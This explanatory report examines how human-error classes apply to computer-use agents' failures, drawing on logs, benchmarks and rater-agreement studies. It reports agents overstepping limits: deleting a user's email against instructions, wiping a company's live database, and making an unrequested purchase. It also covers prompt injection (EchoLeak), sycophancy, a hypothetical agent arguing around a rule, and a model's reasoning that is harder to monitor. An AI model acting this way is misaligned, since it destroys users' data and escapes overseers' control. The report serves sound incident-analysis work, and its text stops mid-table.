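# Telling perceptual slips from goal errors when overseeing computer-use agents

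## How computer-use agents act, and how human error is classified

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by operating a graphical interface or browser. It receives an image of the screen, or a structured description of it, and sends back clicks and keystrokes. Companies sell these agents for office tasks such as filling in online forms, updating customer records and organising calendars.

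Suppose a computer-use agent deletes a folder that the user needed. Different faults can produce the same click. The agent may have aimed at the neighbouring folder and missed. It may have clicked the folder it aimed at, but as part of a bad plan. Or it may have competently followed an instruction that a stranger had hidden in a web page. Whoever has to prevent the next such click needs to know which of these happened, and often has only the record of the run to work from.

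Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, faced a similar problem with pilots, technicians and typists, and from the 1970s on they sorted human errors into classes. They designed these classes for people, who have hands, memories and motives, so how well the classes fit a machine depends partly on how the machine acts.

### One step of an agent

An agent works in a loop. A program around the model, called its scaffolding or harness, captures the state of the interface and passes it to the model with the user's request and some record of earlier steps. The model writes out its reasoning, often in a few sentences, and then an action in a fixed format, such as a left click 412 pixels across and 88 down. The harness performs the action and captures the screen again, and the loop repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or the agent reaches its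 step limit. The set of possible actions is small. *OSWorld*, a page by the research group Epoch AI on a widely used desktop benchmark, lists clicking, typing, scrolling, dragging and waiting.

An agent can receive the interface state as a screenshot, which is only pixels, or as an accessibility tree. The tree is a structured list of windows, buttons and text fields, with their names and roles, that operating systems maintain for screen readers. With a tree, the model can pick an element by name instead of estimating its coordinates. But trees leave some content out, and a drawing canvas may appear as a single blank element. Some agents can also bypass the screen with shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), so they can ruin a file without clicking on anything. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes a system that mixes these commands with mouse and keyboard actions on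 the same virtual machine.

The screen may change between the screenshot and the click. If a pop-up opens in that interval, it can receive a click that was correct for the screenshot the model had. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long desktop tasks from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, calls this difficulty streaming interaction. It treats it separately from changes to the task itself, as when an email arrives halfway through and alters what the user needs.

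Grounding is the part of the step that turns an intended target, such as "the Save button", into the right element or screen coordinates. Some agents split the work between two models. A planner writes the next move in words, and a grounder, a model trained to locate things on screen, converts the words into a position. Other agents use a single end-to-end model for both. The split design makes errors easier to trace afterwards because the planner's instruction is on record. If the planner wrote "click Save" and the grounder pointed at Delete, the error was in the grounding. The source is less clear if the planner wrote "click the button" and the window had six buttons. An end-to-end model may write only that it will store the file and then give coordinates, so the reader has to infer which element it meant to click.

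Models have become much better at grounding, which means locating a described element on the screen. ScreenSpot-Pro tests this in isolation, using screenshots of dense professional software. GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7%, against 76.9% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's September 2026 launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*. It still missed about one target in fourteen. The test screens are deliberately hard, and the miss rate should be far lower on ordinary ones, but long runs leave many chances to miss. Tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* took Claude Opus 4.7 an average of 318 tool calls. If an agent missed only one click in a thousand, and misses were independent of each other, 27% of runs with 318 clicks would still contain at least one miss.

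### What an action log may hold

The action log records a run's actions and, where someone has kept them, its screenshots, written reasoning, tool output and timestamps. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend that developers store by default the complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, including the system prompt, the user's prompts, the web pages the model received, its reasoning, its actions and tool results. They recommend recording every component because the fault may lie outside the model. In their example, a coding agent fails to fix a bug because the scaffolding did not pass on all the error messages in the terminal.

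Even a full log can leave out relevant facts. Ezell and colleagues point out that browser snapshots may not reveal whether the user or the agent accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session. Logs also expire. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a default retention period of 30 days for safety monitoring, with a zero-retention option for eligible customers for now, so the provider's copy may be gone by the time an investigator looks for it six weeks later.

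When a run becomes too long for the model to take in at once, the harness may replace the earlier steps with a summary. OpenAI acknowledges that each summary can drop details, such as why a fix failed. If a log kept the full history but omitted the summary, the model would appear to have information it no longer had.

The agent's written reasoning appears to be the most direct evidence of what it was trying to do, but it is also the least certain. Ezell and colleagues caution that it does not always match the process that produced the action. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's in tests that explicitly asked the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI attributed this partly to the model's greater control over what it writes on simple tasks and partly to its solving problems in fewer written steps. Choosing where to click is a simple task, so the reasoning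 may be least informative when a reader wants to know which button the model meant.

### How well agents now perform

When the original OSWorld benchmark appeared in 2024, with 369 tasks, people completed 72.36% of the tasks they tried, while the best agent completed 12.24%. According to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, the benchmark's makers blamed inaccurate grounding, too little knowledge of how the software works, weak long-range planning, and trouble recovering from errors. By August 2026, agents had passed that human figure on a corrected version of the test. *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results published by the company Yutori, lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% as an end-to-end model, with no accessibility tree and no code, and the best system of any kind at 90.2%.

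Those numbers are a weaker measure of clicking ability than they seem. Epoch AI found that about 15% of the original OSWorld tasks need only a terminal, that scripts can replace much of the intended mouse work in another 30%, and that about 10% contain serious errors.

OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, is much harder. It has 108 workflows, and the median one takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. According to Epoch AI, the binary score counts only tasks in which every checkpoint passes, while the partial score averages the share of checkpoints that pass. The best model at release, Claude Opus 4.8, had a binary score of 20.6% and a partial score of 54.8%.

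Scores have climbed since. On OSWorld 2.1, counting partial credit on the tasks that run without internet access, Anthropic listed these results in November 2026:

| Model | OSWorld 2.1, offline set, partial score |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 89.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 81.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79.5% |

None of this can be compared directly with the June results. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on the offline part of version 2.0, seven points lower than in Anthropic's table. Partial credit also overstates how useful an agent is to someone who needs the whole task done. According to the tracking site Steel.dev, Claude Fable 5.1 earned 77.9% partial credit on version 2.0 but completed 41.7% of the tasks, in a run for which Anthropic had modified both the tasks and the grading. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 earned 66.9% partial credit and completed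 32.0% of the tasks.

The causes of failure matter more than the totals for telling one kind of fault from another, and those causes have shifted. *OSWorld 2.0* found that agents performed local actions well but failed because they dropped constraints the user had stated, missed information that arrived mid-task, guessed when they could have asked, and skipped verification. They used under 7% of their budget to find and fix their own errors. In 2024, bad grounding was among the main complaints, but by mid-2026 misplaced clicks had become a minor cause of failed tasks. This finding comes from models that newer ones have overtaken. Benchmark scores also measure how much work gets done, so a rare misclick that deletes something valuable would hardly change them.

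### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

In the early 1980s, the psychologist Donald Norman distinguished slips from mistakes by whether the person intended the right thing. In a slip, the person intends the right action but does something else, such as pressing the lift button for the fourth floor instead of the third. A mistake is an action that goes as intended but follows from a wrong intention, as when a driver takes the motorway to save time on a day it is closed. Panko (2008), in *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors*, restates the distinction as one between planning and implementation, where a wrong plan is a mistake even if the person carries it out well.

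James Reason, a British psychologist, built on this in his book *Human Error* (1990). His scheme separates slips from lapses, which happen inside the head and are typically failures of memory, as when a person walks into the kitchen and cannot recall why, or sends an email without the attachment. It also separates violations from errors. *Thinking is Bad* (Panko, 2008) defines violations as wilful departures from required practices. A driver who knowingly does 80 in a 60 zone because she is late commits a violation. Like most people who break such rules, she has no wish to hurt anyone.

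In 1974 the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen and a colleague, Jensen, studied how experienced technicians traced faults in equipment, and distinguished three levels of control over behaviour. Much of the work was skill-based, consisting of practised movements, such as applying a voltmeter, that need hardly any attention. When skill was not enough, the technicians used rules they had learned on the job, such as checking first that the device is plugged in. When no rule applied, they reasoned from general knowledge of electronics, a slow and error-prone process.

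Reason later combined the two schemes. *OntoPret* (Ellis, Severyn and colleagues, 2025) summarises the result: slips and lapses belong to the skill-based level, mistakes are either rule-based or knowledge-based, and violations are classed separately because they are intentional.

Misperception does not clearly fit this classification. A clerk who reads 1,250 on a smudged invoice as 7,250 and then types 7,250 has typed what she intended, so by Norman's test this is no simple slip, yet her plan to copy the figure was also sound. Aviation investigators met such cases often enough to give them their own category. The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann published in 2000, sorts the causes of accidents into four levels, from the organisation down through supervision and preconditions to the unsafe act itself. Among unsafe acts, it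 lists perceptual errors separately from skill-based errors, decision errors and violations. The standard examples are a pilot who misjudges height over dark ground or loses track of which way is up in cloud. In HFACS, the error is the pilot's wrong response, and the illusion is a condition that led to it. A driver who brakes too late in fog because the car ahead seemed further away has made the same kind of error.

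### The form of an error and its cause

All these classes refer to something an observer cannot see. In the early 1990s Erik Hollnagel, a specialist in human reliability, borrowed the words "phenotype" and "genotype" from genetics to make this point. The phenotype of an erroneous action is its observable form, such as being too early, too late, in the wrong direction, on the wrong object, or out of order. The genotype is whatever in the person or the situation caused it. One form can have many causes. If a nurse picks up the wrong vial, a camera would show that she acted on the wrong object, but not whether she misread the label, forgot which patient she was treating, wrongly believed this was the right drug, or meant to steal it.

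The terms slip, lapse, mistake and violation classify errors by cause, but a record mostly shows the form an error took. Nearly all research on spreadsheet errors examines finished files, and Panko concluded that all the evidence in such work describes forms, although nearly every published scheme explains them by causes. Errors of planning and memory happen "off the spreadsheet" and leave few traces in it. Panko was equally doubtful that Rasmussen's levels could be identified from a finished file. Rasmussen and Jensen had watched the work as it happened, and one normally has to hear people think aloud to know whether they are applying a rule or reasoning from general knowledge.

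An action log gives far more evidence about an error than the finished spreadsheets Panko had, but less than a technician thinking aloud. It preserves the order of events, and the fullest logs include the agent's running commentary. However, the commentary may not match what produced the action, and a log without it shows only what form the errors took. Ezell and colleagues sort agents' failures by whether observation, understanding, decision or execution broke down. Because logs have these limits, they use the labels to suggest hypotheses about an incident and do not take them to imply a human-like mental state.

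### Why the classes were drawn

Panko, following the error researchers John Senders and Neville Moray, notes that the best way to classify errors depends on the purpose. A court, for example, needs categories that assign responsibility, while a designer needs categories that call for different repairs. Most of the schemes above serve the designer. Slips call for changes to the equipment, such as setting controls further apart or putting a guard over the dangerous one, because a skilled person who already knows what to do gains little from more instruction. The usual remedy for lapses is a checklist or a reminder. Mistakes call for training, or for better information before the decision. When people violate a rule, a manager has to find out why, and the reason may be that they cannot do the job on time without breaking it. Perceptual errors call for better light and clearer displays, and for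 pilots who trust their instruments over their senses.

How well these pairings work is an empirical question, and Panko says only that different errors "may require different countermeasures". He also argues that a distinction between errors needs some other justification if it makes no difference to how people act. The distinction between accident and intent most clearly does make a difference. Ellis and colleagues, who write about robots that share a workspace with people, consider it crucial that the robot can tell a slip from a deliberate violation, because the right response depends on it. The robot can wait while a worker picks up a part he has fumbled, but waiting will not help if he has taken the guard off a saw to work faster.

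## Applying the human error classes to an agent's steps

A user asks a computer-use agent to archive the March invoice. The accounting program shows one invoice per row, with March above April, and each row ends in a small archive icon with a bin icon to its right. The log records a single click, which deleted the April invoice. The click hit the wrong invoice and performed the wrong operation, so a full explanation has to cover both errors.

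James Reason sorted human errors by asking a few questions in order, which he sets out in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*. He asked whether the person meant to act at all, whether the action went as planned (if not, it was a slip or a lapse), and whether it achieved what the person wanted (if not, it was probably a mistake). Nobody can answer these questions from a click alone. At least eight different histories could have produced this one:

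| What may have happened | Class | Further evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent aimed at March's archive box and hit April's bin, one row down and one icon across | Slip | The written plan names March's archive box, and the click falls at the near edge of the bin |
| The agent read "Apr" as "Mar" and took the bin for an archive box | Perceptual slip | The reasoning describes April's row as March's, and the click falls in the middle of the bin |
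| A summary of earlier steps had shrunk the request to "tidy up the invoices" | Lapse | Steps before the summary respect the request, and the summary omits it |
| The agent believed the bin only hides a row, and cleared April away to get a better view of March | Planning mistake | The plan gives this reason, and the agent then goes on to archive March |
| The agent had a rule against deleting without permission and deleted anyway, to save a step | Violation | The rule was in the model's input, and the reasoning mentions it and argues around it |
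| A note on the page told the agent to delete the newest invoice | Goal error | The recorded page contains the note, and the plan changes after the agent reads it |
| Training had given the agent a tendency to empty lists | Goal error | The agent deletes things in unrelated tasks where nothing on the page suggests it |
| The page was still loading, and its layout shifted just before the click | None, since the fault lay outside the agent | The coordinates match March's archive box in the earlier screenshot |

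Some of these can occur together. An agent might misread the month and also misunderstand the bin.

### Where neighbouring classes meet

*CUADebug* (2026), which traces failed runs back to the step that caused them, distinguishes perception errors from grounding errors. An agent makes a perception error when it misunderstands what is visible, and a grounding error when it understands what is visible but hits the wrong place. *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction, with the example of an agent that clicks accurately on "Sign Up" when it needed "Log In".

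*Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026) counts a failure as a grounding error only if the agent's raw reasoning also indicates the right target. Under that rule, a reviewer could not classify the invoice click as a grounding error if the log held no written reasoning. The position of the click is a poor substitute for that reasoning. A click at the edge of the bin suggests a near miss, but a click in the middle may come from an agent that chose the bin as its target, or from a grounder that confused the two icons and located the wrong one precisely.

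Calling an error a lapse requires evidence that the agent had the information and lost it. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, connected an agent running on the software OpenClaw to her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she said so, but it started deleting. In her account, which Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, her inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which replaces earlier steps with a summary, and her instruction was lost in the process. She had not ruled out another explanation. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she says she had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, and might have missed one. If so, the agent may have been following that instruction, and a better summary might not have stopped it. A complete log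 could help decide between the two explanations, because it would contain both the summary and the files. Neither fully explains why the agent carried on after she typed "Do not do that". The harness may not have delivered her messages until the job was over.

A planning mistake can come from a false belief about how a control works. *Toward An Action Based Taxonomy of Human Errors in Medicine* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2002) describes a physician who set an oxygen knob between 1 and 2 litres a minute, not realising that it had only separate settings. A coding agent may have made the same kind of mistake in April 2026 at PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car-rental firms. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the agent was doing a routine job in a test copy of the company's system when it deleted the live database and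 its backups with a single command. Pignati's *The 9-Second Post-Mortem* reports that when the founder asked what had happened, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test copy.

One run can also contain several failures. Suppose that after the stray click, the program displayed "Delete the April invoice?" and the agent pressed OK. *CUADebug* and *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) both label a run by its earliest decisive failure, but it is not obvious which failure that is here. The stray click led to the prompt, but the invoice was safe until the agent confirmed. A single label would hide that there were two chances to prevent the loss.

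### Observation, understanding, decision-making and execution

Ezell and colleagues put the agent's own failure last in the chain of causes that leads to harm. System factors, such as training data, the system prompt or faulty scaffolding, make an incident more likely. Contextual factors, such as a vague request, a tool with too much access or malicious text on a web page, help cause it. Ezell and colleagues call the agent's own failures cognitive errors and sort them by four functions that an agent repeats in order: observation, understanding, decision-making and action execution.

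They illustrate the four kinds of failure with a coding assistant that has to add Stripe, a payment service, to a web application. Observation fails if the assistant overlooks part of the existing code and so plans to duplicate it. Understanding fails if it does not grasp that a subscription means charging customers repeatedly. Decision-making fails if it builds its own form for card details when Stripe supplies a safer one. Execution fails if it chooses well but leaves out the code that handles errors.

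These functions match the human classes only loosely. Missing March's archive box is a failure of execution, and a false belief about the bin is one of understanding. The framework splits lapses between two functions, listing inadequate memory capacity under observation and forgetting a goal under decision-making. Goal errors are also hard to pick out, because misinterpreting the user's intentions and prioritizing the wrong goal both count as decision-making failures, as does planning to use a tool that the agent cannot access. If an investigator recorded the invoice click only as a "decision-making failure", readers could not tell whether the agent had planned badly or had been pursuing someone else's goal.

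The other two levels of the chain partly make up for this. If a note on the page caused the deletion, the page supplied the note, the scaffolding failed to filter it out, and the agent obeyed it. Each of these facts suggests a different repair.

Ezell and colleagues offer these labels as hypotheses, not as claims about a human-like mind. "The agent misunderstood the bin" is therefore shorthand for a hypothesis that an investigator can test, for instance by asking the agent what the bin does.

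### When the agent misreads the screen

An agent that misreads April's row as March's and the bin as an archive box acts sensibly on what it has read. Reason classes such errors as slips or lapses. His examples of "recognition failures" include train drivers who see a red signal as green because they are used to seeing green there. Zhang and colleagues also call misreadings slips. They divide an action into seven stages, from setting a goal to evaluating the result, and allow slips at every stage but mistakes only at the first three, where a person decides what to do. One of their examples of a slip is reading a flashing yellow light on a medical device as non-critical when it means the situation is critical. Yet *042 Errors*, an entry in a handbook of design principles, uses an almost identical case as its example of a mistake, in which a nurse misinterprets an alarm and then gives the wrong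 medicine. Shappell and Wiegmann (2000), in *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, avoid choosing between slip and mistake by giving perceptual errors their own class.

The schemes disagree because one act can carry out several intentions at once. If the agent intended to archive the March invoice, the click was a slip because it failed to carry out that intention. If the agent intended to click that particular icon, the click was a mistake because it carried out the wrong intention. Both descriptions are accurate, but the first is more useful for repairing the agent, because a sharper screenshot or a second check of the label would help and better planning would not.

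That advice holds only if the agent knows what the icon means. Zhang and colleagues class it as a mistake when hospital staff saw a blinking red light on a device and had never learned that it signalled a fault. Under their scheme, it would have been a slip if the staff had known the signal and misread it. To test an agent, one can show the model a large, clear picture of the bin icon and ask what the icon does. A right answer suggests that the model misread the small version, but if the answer is wrong, sharper screenshots are unlikely to help.

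Agent researchers have mostly followed aviation in treating perception errors as a separate class. *OSReward* (2026), a test of models that judge agents' runs, sorts failures into perception, reasoning-and-planning, action and memory errors. Its perception class includes misreading text and overlooking a loading sign or an error pop-up. It also has a tag for failures that the agent did not cause, which would apply to the invoice click if the layout had shifted.

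### Whether the agent knew the rule

Breaking a rule counts as a violation only if the actor knew the rule. Shappell and Wiegmann list "omitted checklist item" among skill-based errors and "failed to use the radar altimeter" (which measures height above the ground) among violations. In both cases the pilot omits something required, but the violation is deliberate.

It is less clear what it means for an agent to know a rule. The rule may have appeared in the model's training data, in its input at that step, or in its written reasoning just before the act. An overseer can check the last two in a good log. When the PocketOS agent explained the deletion, it quoted the safety principles it had been given, according to Pignati. That shows it could retrieve them when it wrote the explanation, but not that they influenced the command. If it did guess that only the test copy was at risk, it may have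 treated the rules as irrelevant. Reason notes that failing to follow a standard procedure can be both an error and a violation, and this case could be both.

Ezell and colleagues had the same problem with EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. They could not tell from public information whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's requests, or had identified them and complied anyway.

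### Models with no separate intention

An end-to-end model has no planner's instruction that can be treated as its intention. There may even be no fact about which icon the model meant to click, apart from where it clicked.

Robotics research shows a difficulty in applying the human error classes to agents. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026) uses them to classify the failures of robots run by vision-language-action models, which convert camera images and an instruction into movements. Carrying out the wrong task counts as a mistake, failing to grasp an object as a slip, and being unable to leave the starting position as a lapse. An onlooker can apply all of these labels, but they reveal little about causes. A motionless robot, for example, may have lost its plan or never had one. The labels suit a study of how reliable a robot seems to people, since people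 react to what they see, but they would be of little help in repairing the robot.

One can replace the missing intention with a claim about ability. Suppose someone repeatedly shows the model the same screenshot and asks it to point to March's archive box. If it finds the box every time, its failure in the run looks like a slip. If it always points to April's bin, the problem is more systematic. "Slip" then describes the model's behavior over many trials, so it does not require a hidden intention behind any one click.

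### Three sources of goal error

By Reason's questions, an agent that deletes the April invoice because a web page told it to has made no error. It intended to delete the invoice, the action went as planned, and it got the result it wanted. His questions compare an act with the actor's own intention, whereas an agent is supposed to serve the user's. A broader definition from John Senders and Neville Moray, which Panko quotes, also counts as an error an action "not desired by a set of rules or an external observer". Goal errors are errors under that definition. None of *OSReward*'s four error types is specifically for goal errors, though a scheme built for scoring ordinary tasks may seldom need such a type.

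A goal error can begin with a misread request. Suppose the supplier bills a month late, so the invoice for March's work carries an April date. The agent may have taken "the March invoice" to mean that one, and "archive" to mean "clear away". This differs from a planning mistake, in which the agent understands what the user wants but goes wrong in how to do it. An agent that misread the request would give the wrong answer if asked which invoice the user meant. The evidence for a misreading is in the wording of the request and in whatever the user said earlier. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case that is harder to classify. A journalist asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen on his card for about $31. Operator may have read "find" as "get", but a trained tendency to finish purchases would have looked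 the same in a single run.

An injected instruction comes from a third party through something the agent reads while working, such as the memo line of an invoice. To find it, an investigator needs everything the model received. A screenshot may not be enough if the agent also read the page's underlying text, where an attacker can hide words that no human visitor would see.

A run may contain no evidence of an aim the agent acquired in training. Ezell and colleagues list feedback that rewards the wrong target, such as human approval, among the possible causes. They describe an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o overly flattering. OpenAI wrote only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, "may have played a part" in combination. If a developer with its own training records could not be more definite, a user with one log and one missing invoice cannot expect to be.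 The user would need many other runs in which the agent also deleted things when neither the request nor the page called for it.

The source of the problem also determines who can fix it. A user can reword an unclear request, whoever runs the harness can filter pages or restrict what the agent may do after reading them, and only the developer can change the training.

### What a finished file leaves out

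Spreadsheet researchers have long tried to infer the causes of errors from finished spreadsheets. In a study that Panko ran with Richard Halverson, both researchers classified the same 209 errors and disagreed about only one, which appeared in the spreadsheets of three participants who had added expenses to revenue instead of subtracting them. One researcher called this a logic error, and the other called it a mechanical error, meaning that the participants had merely entered the wrong sign. The plus sign in the cell was compatible with either explanation, and the researchers settled on mechanical after a discussion.

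The choice of classes also affected what the error counts showed. In a later set of 82 spreadsheets, mechanical errors made up 41% of all errors, which Panko divided into slips (19%) and lapses (22%). Many of the lapses occurred when people had to take in a series of unit costs for labour and materials over two years, which seemed to overload their memories. More careful typing would not have prevented these lapses. Panko wanted researchers to validate the distinction between slips, lapses and mistakes before relying on it for finished files.

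A finished product also hides the errors that people have already corrected. Carl Martin Allwood observed students solving mathematical problems and counted 327 errors. About 60% were errors of execution, such as miscalculations, but the students caught 83% of these, so they made up only 29% of the errors that remained. Skipped steps were only 9% of the original errors, but the students noticed none of them, so they also made up 29% of the remaining errors. Someone who saw only the final answers would have thought the two kinds were equally common.

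An action log can preserve a wrong click that the agent noticed and undid. But a study that examines only failed runs repeats the spreadsheet problem, because it leaves out runs in which the agent recovered. So the finding that misplaced clicks now cause few failed tasks may understate how often agents misclick.

Another option is to classify incidents by the observable evidence in the source reports, without inferring intentions, as Wang and colleagues did with 695 incidents from two public databases. One of their categories, boundary violation, covers any agent that reaches further or does more than the user understood they had delegated, and it fits 261 of the incidents. It would fit the invoice click under almost any of the eight histories. Their corpus also includes a Claude Cowork agent that was cleaning up a desktop when a folder with some 15 years of family photographs disappeared,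 and a Google Antigravity agent that deleted an entire drive partition while clearing one project's cache. Wang and colleagues were studying what users could know, see, stop and undo, so they didn't need to know whether the agent had misread a folder name or misunderstood a command, but someone trying to prevent the next deletion would.

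## How well raters agree when they classify failures from logs

Anyone trying to prevent another deletion has to identify the cause of the last one from the log, and a second reader may identify a different cause. If careful readers often disagree, a label such as "slip" or "planning mistake" is a weak basis for choosing a repair. Most published agreement figures for computer-use agents cover whether a run failed, which is easier to judge than why it failed.

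### An audit of 150 failed runs

The most direct measurement of rater agreement is *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, a July 2026 audit of 150 existing public runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Of these, 57 were desktop runs from OSWorld and 93 were web runs from WebArena, VisualWebArena, WorkArena and AssistantBench. Each record held the agent's written reasoning, actions and screenshots.

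Raters first decided whether the agent had really failed, because the benchmark's scoring program might have rejected a good result, the task might have been impossible, or the record might have had too little detail to tell. They then named a cause only for the genuine failures.

The first stage showed that 23 of the 150 verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 of these runs, the agent had done the task but the checker rejected the result. WebArena, for example, failed an agent that had correctly picked out the five single-book recommendations from a list of posts. In the other seven, the task or its environment was broken. One OSWorld task, for instance, required the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery data. Another five runs remained unclear. An overseer who sorted these failures by cause without first checking the verdicts would have assigned a false cause to about one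 run in seven.

That left 122 genuine failures, which the auditors sorted as follows:

| Group | Cause | Runs | Share of group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Planning in circles, with no workable alternative | 20 | |
| | Breaking the terms of the task | 18 | |
| | Relying on a feature that does not exist | 5 | 35.2% |
| Execution and grounding | Wrong coordinates or wrong control | 9 | |
| | Invalid tool arguments or a limit on possible actions | 6 | |
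| | Losing information from earlier steps | 2 | 13.9% |
| Verification and feedback | Repeating an action that changes nothing | 36 | |
| | Stopping too early | 8 | |
| | Checking wrongly or not at all | 4 | 39.3% |
| Other | Outside the three groups | 6 | 4.9% |
| Ambiguous | Evidence fits more than one group | 8 | 6.6% |

The nine runs with a wrong control are the closest to slips, and they make up 7.4% of the total. The two runs with lost information are lapses. Goal errors have no separate row. An agent that misread the request and one that ignored a stated limit could both fall under "breaking the terms of the task", though the two errors need different fixes.

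Labelling each run by its earliest decisive failure requires fine distinctions. When an agent keeps repeating itself, for example, the failure is one of planning if the agent cannot think of another approach, but one of verification if it has a workable plan and does not notice that its action had no effect. The auditors chose verification for a WorkArena agent that clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results".

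Under this rule, if an agent keeps clicking the same wrong spot, the decisive failure is that it did not notice its mistake, so the 7.4% leaves out some runs with missed clicks.

### Agreement on the verdict and on the cause

GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model separately labelled all 150 runs using the same written instructions, and they gave the same first-stage verdict on 92.7% of them. This agreement is only limited evidence of careful labelling, because most of the runs were genuine failures, and two careless raters who called nearly every run a genuine failure would also agree most of the time.

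Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the observed share of agreement, and p_e is the share to expect if each rater handed out labels at random but in their usual proportions, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. If two raters each call 90% of runs genuine, by chance they will both choose "genuine" for 81% of runs and both choose something else for 1%, so 82% agreement gives a kappa of 0. The audit's published figures imply chance agreement of about 75%. The models' agreement was 71% of the way from there to perfect agreement, which is a kappa of 0.71.

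The models' kappa on the causes of genuine failures was only 0.41, the bottom of the range that a common convention calls "moderate" (0.41 to 0.60). They differed on the verdict or the cause in 74 of the 150 runs. In 11 of those they differed on the verdict, and in the other 63 they agreed on the verdict but put the run in different categories.

Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the runs without seeing the models' answers or each other's. These were all 74 runs the models had disagreed on and 30 they had agreed on. The two groups agreed on 85.6% of the 104 runs, for a kappa of 0.59. People would probably agree more often on an ordinary sample, because this one was chosen to include every run the models disagreed on.

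The 0.59 probably refers to verdicts rather than causes, though the paper does not state which. A kappa of 0.59 with 85.6% agreement implies chance agreement of about 65%, which is far too high for raters choosing among nine or more causes. If the 0.59 does refer to verdicts, the audit reports no figure for how well people agree with each other about why a run failed.

People and models agreed less well, with a kappa between 0.19 and 0.32 on the same 104 runs across the four pairings of a human group with a model. Assuming again that these are verdicts, the two models matched each other on 93 runs and the two human groups matched on 89, but no human group matched a model on more than 85. Agreement between models is a poor substitute for agreement with people. One reason, according to *OSReward*, is that strong model judges tend to go wrong on the same difficult runs, so a majority vote of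 three beat the best single judge by only about a percentage point. An overseer who wants a second opinion on a serious failure would do better to ask a person. The auditors mostly did so, although the labels for 46 undisputed runs come from the two models alone.

Raters sometimes disagree even about whether a run succeeded, which is a simpler judgment than why it failed. For *OSReward*, three annotators tried out the software, then independently judged whether each of 1,128 runs had succeeded and wrote down their reasons. They were unanimous on 75% of the runs, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.797 (a statistic related to kappa that works with more than two raters). Senior reviewers handled the other runs. The annotators also tagged causes of failure, but the alpha does not cover those tags.

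*CUADebug* instead compares models' labels with human labels for 184 failed OSWorld runs. Several people labelled each run and resolved their differences by discussion. Depending on the model and method, models matched the human choice among four broad classes in 38.5% to 61.3% of cases. But people had put 110 of the 184 runs in one class, reasoning and control, so always choosing that class would have scored about 60%. Models named both the exact subtype and the exact step in 3.3% to 19.6% of cases.

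Panko and Halverson, by contrast, disagreed on only one of their 209 spreadsheet errors. They applied their own scheme to small, finished files, where a wrong formula is in a known cell. An agent's log may contain hundreds of steps, many of them consequences of earlier ones, and raters have to agree on where the failure began before they can agree on its type.

### Raters without screenshots

The auditors also had both models label the runs again without the screenshots. GPT-5.5 changed 12 verdicts and Claude changed 13. The number of runs they spotted that the checker had wrongly failed fell from 14 to 8 for GPT-5.5 and from 10 to 6 for Claude. The kappa between the two models fell from 0.71 to 0.60. The auditors conclude that screenshots are also necessary for diagnosing causes. That is plausible, since text alone can hardly reveal that an agent misread a label, but the published figures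 cover only verdicts.

The *OSReward* results seem to point the other way. Varying the number of final screenshots from one to sixteen barely changed the judges' accuracy, while removing the text of the agent's thoughts and actions lowered it by 7.2 percentage points and reversed 22.7% of verdicts. But the judges still had at least one screenshot in these tests, and one screenshot of the final state may be enough to show whether a file was saved.

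*OSReward* also reports that running the same judge twice on identical input, with some randomness in its output, flipped 6% to 9% of verdicts. The changes in the audit, 12 and 13 out of 150, are about that size, so they could be largely noise. The drop in the number of wrongly failed runs each model spotted is better evidence, because it occurred in both models.

Perceptual slips are the failures that a judge relying on text is most likely to miss. If an agent clicks Delete while its reasoning describes clicking Archive, the error doesn't appear in the reasoning. On the hardest *OSReward* runs, judges were worst at catching perception failures, followed by action failures. They did better with planning failures, which show up in the written reasoning. A count of slips based on a model's reading of the log may therefore be too low.

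### How much the counts differ

Three more studies give counts to compare with the audit. Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ElderBench*, tested phone agents on requests collected from 28 older adults in China, and examined by hand all 63 failures of the agent AutoGLM on live apps. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GUI vs. CLI*, compared agents that work on the screen with agents that use typed commands, and labelled 80 failures of GPT-5.4 working on the screen. Chen, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *EgoUseBench*, gave agents web tasks such as shopping. In some tasks, the agent had to work out what the user meant from video filmed from the user's viewpoint. The researchers had a model label most of the failures.

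| Source | Failures labelled | Labels per run | Errors of seeing or clicking | Largest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
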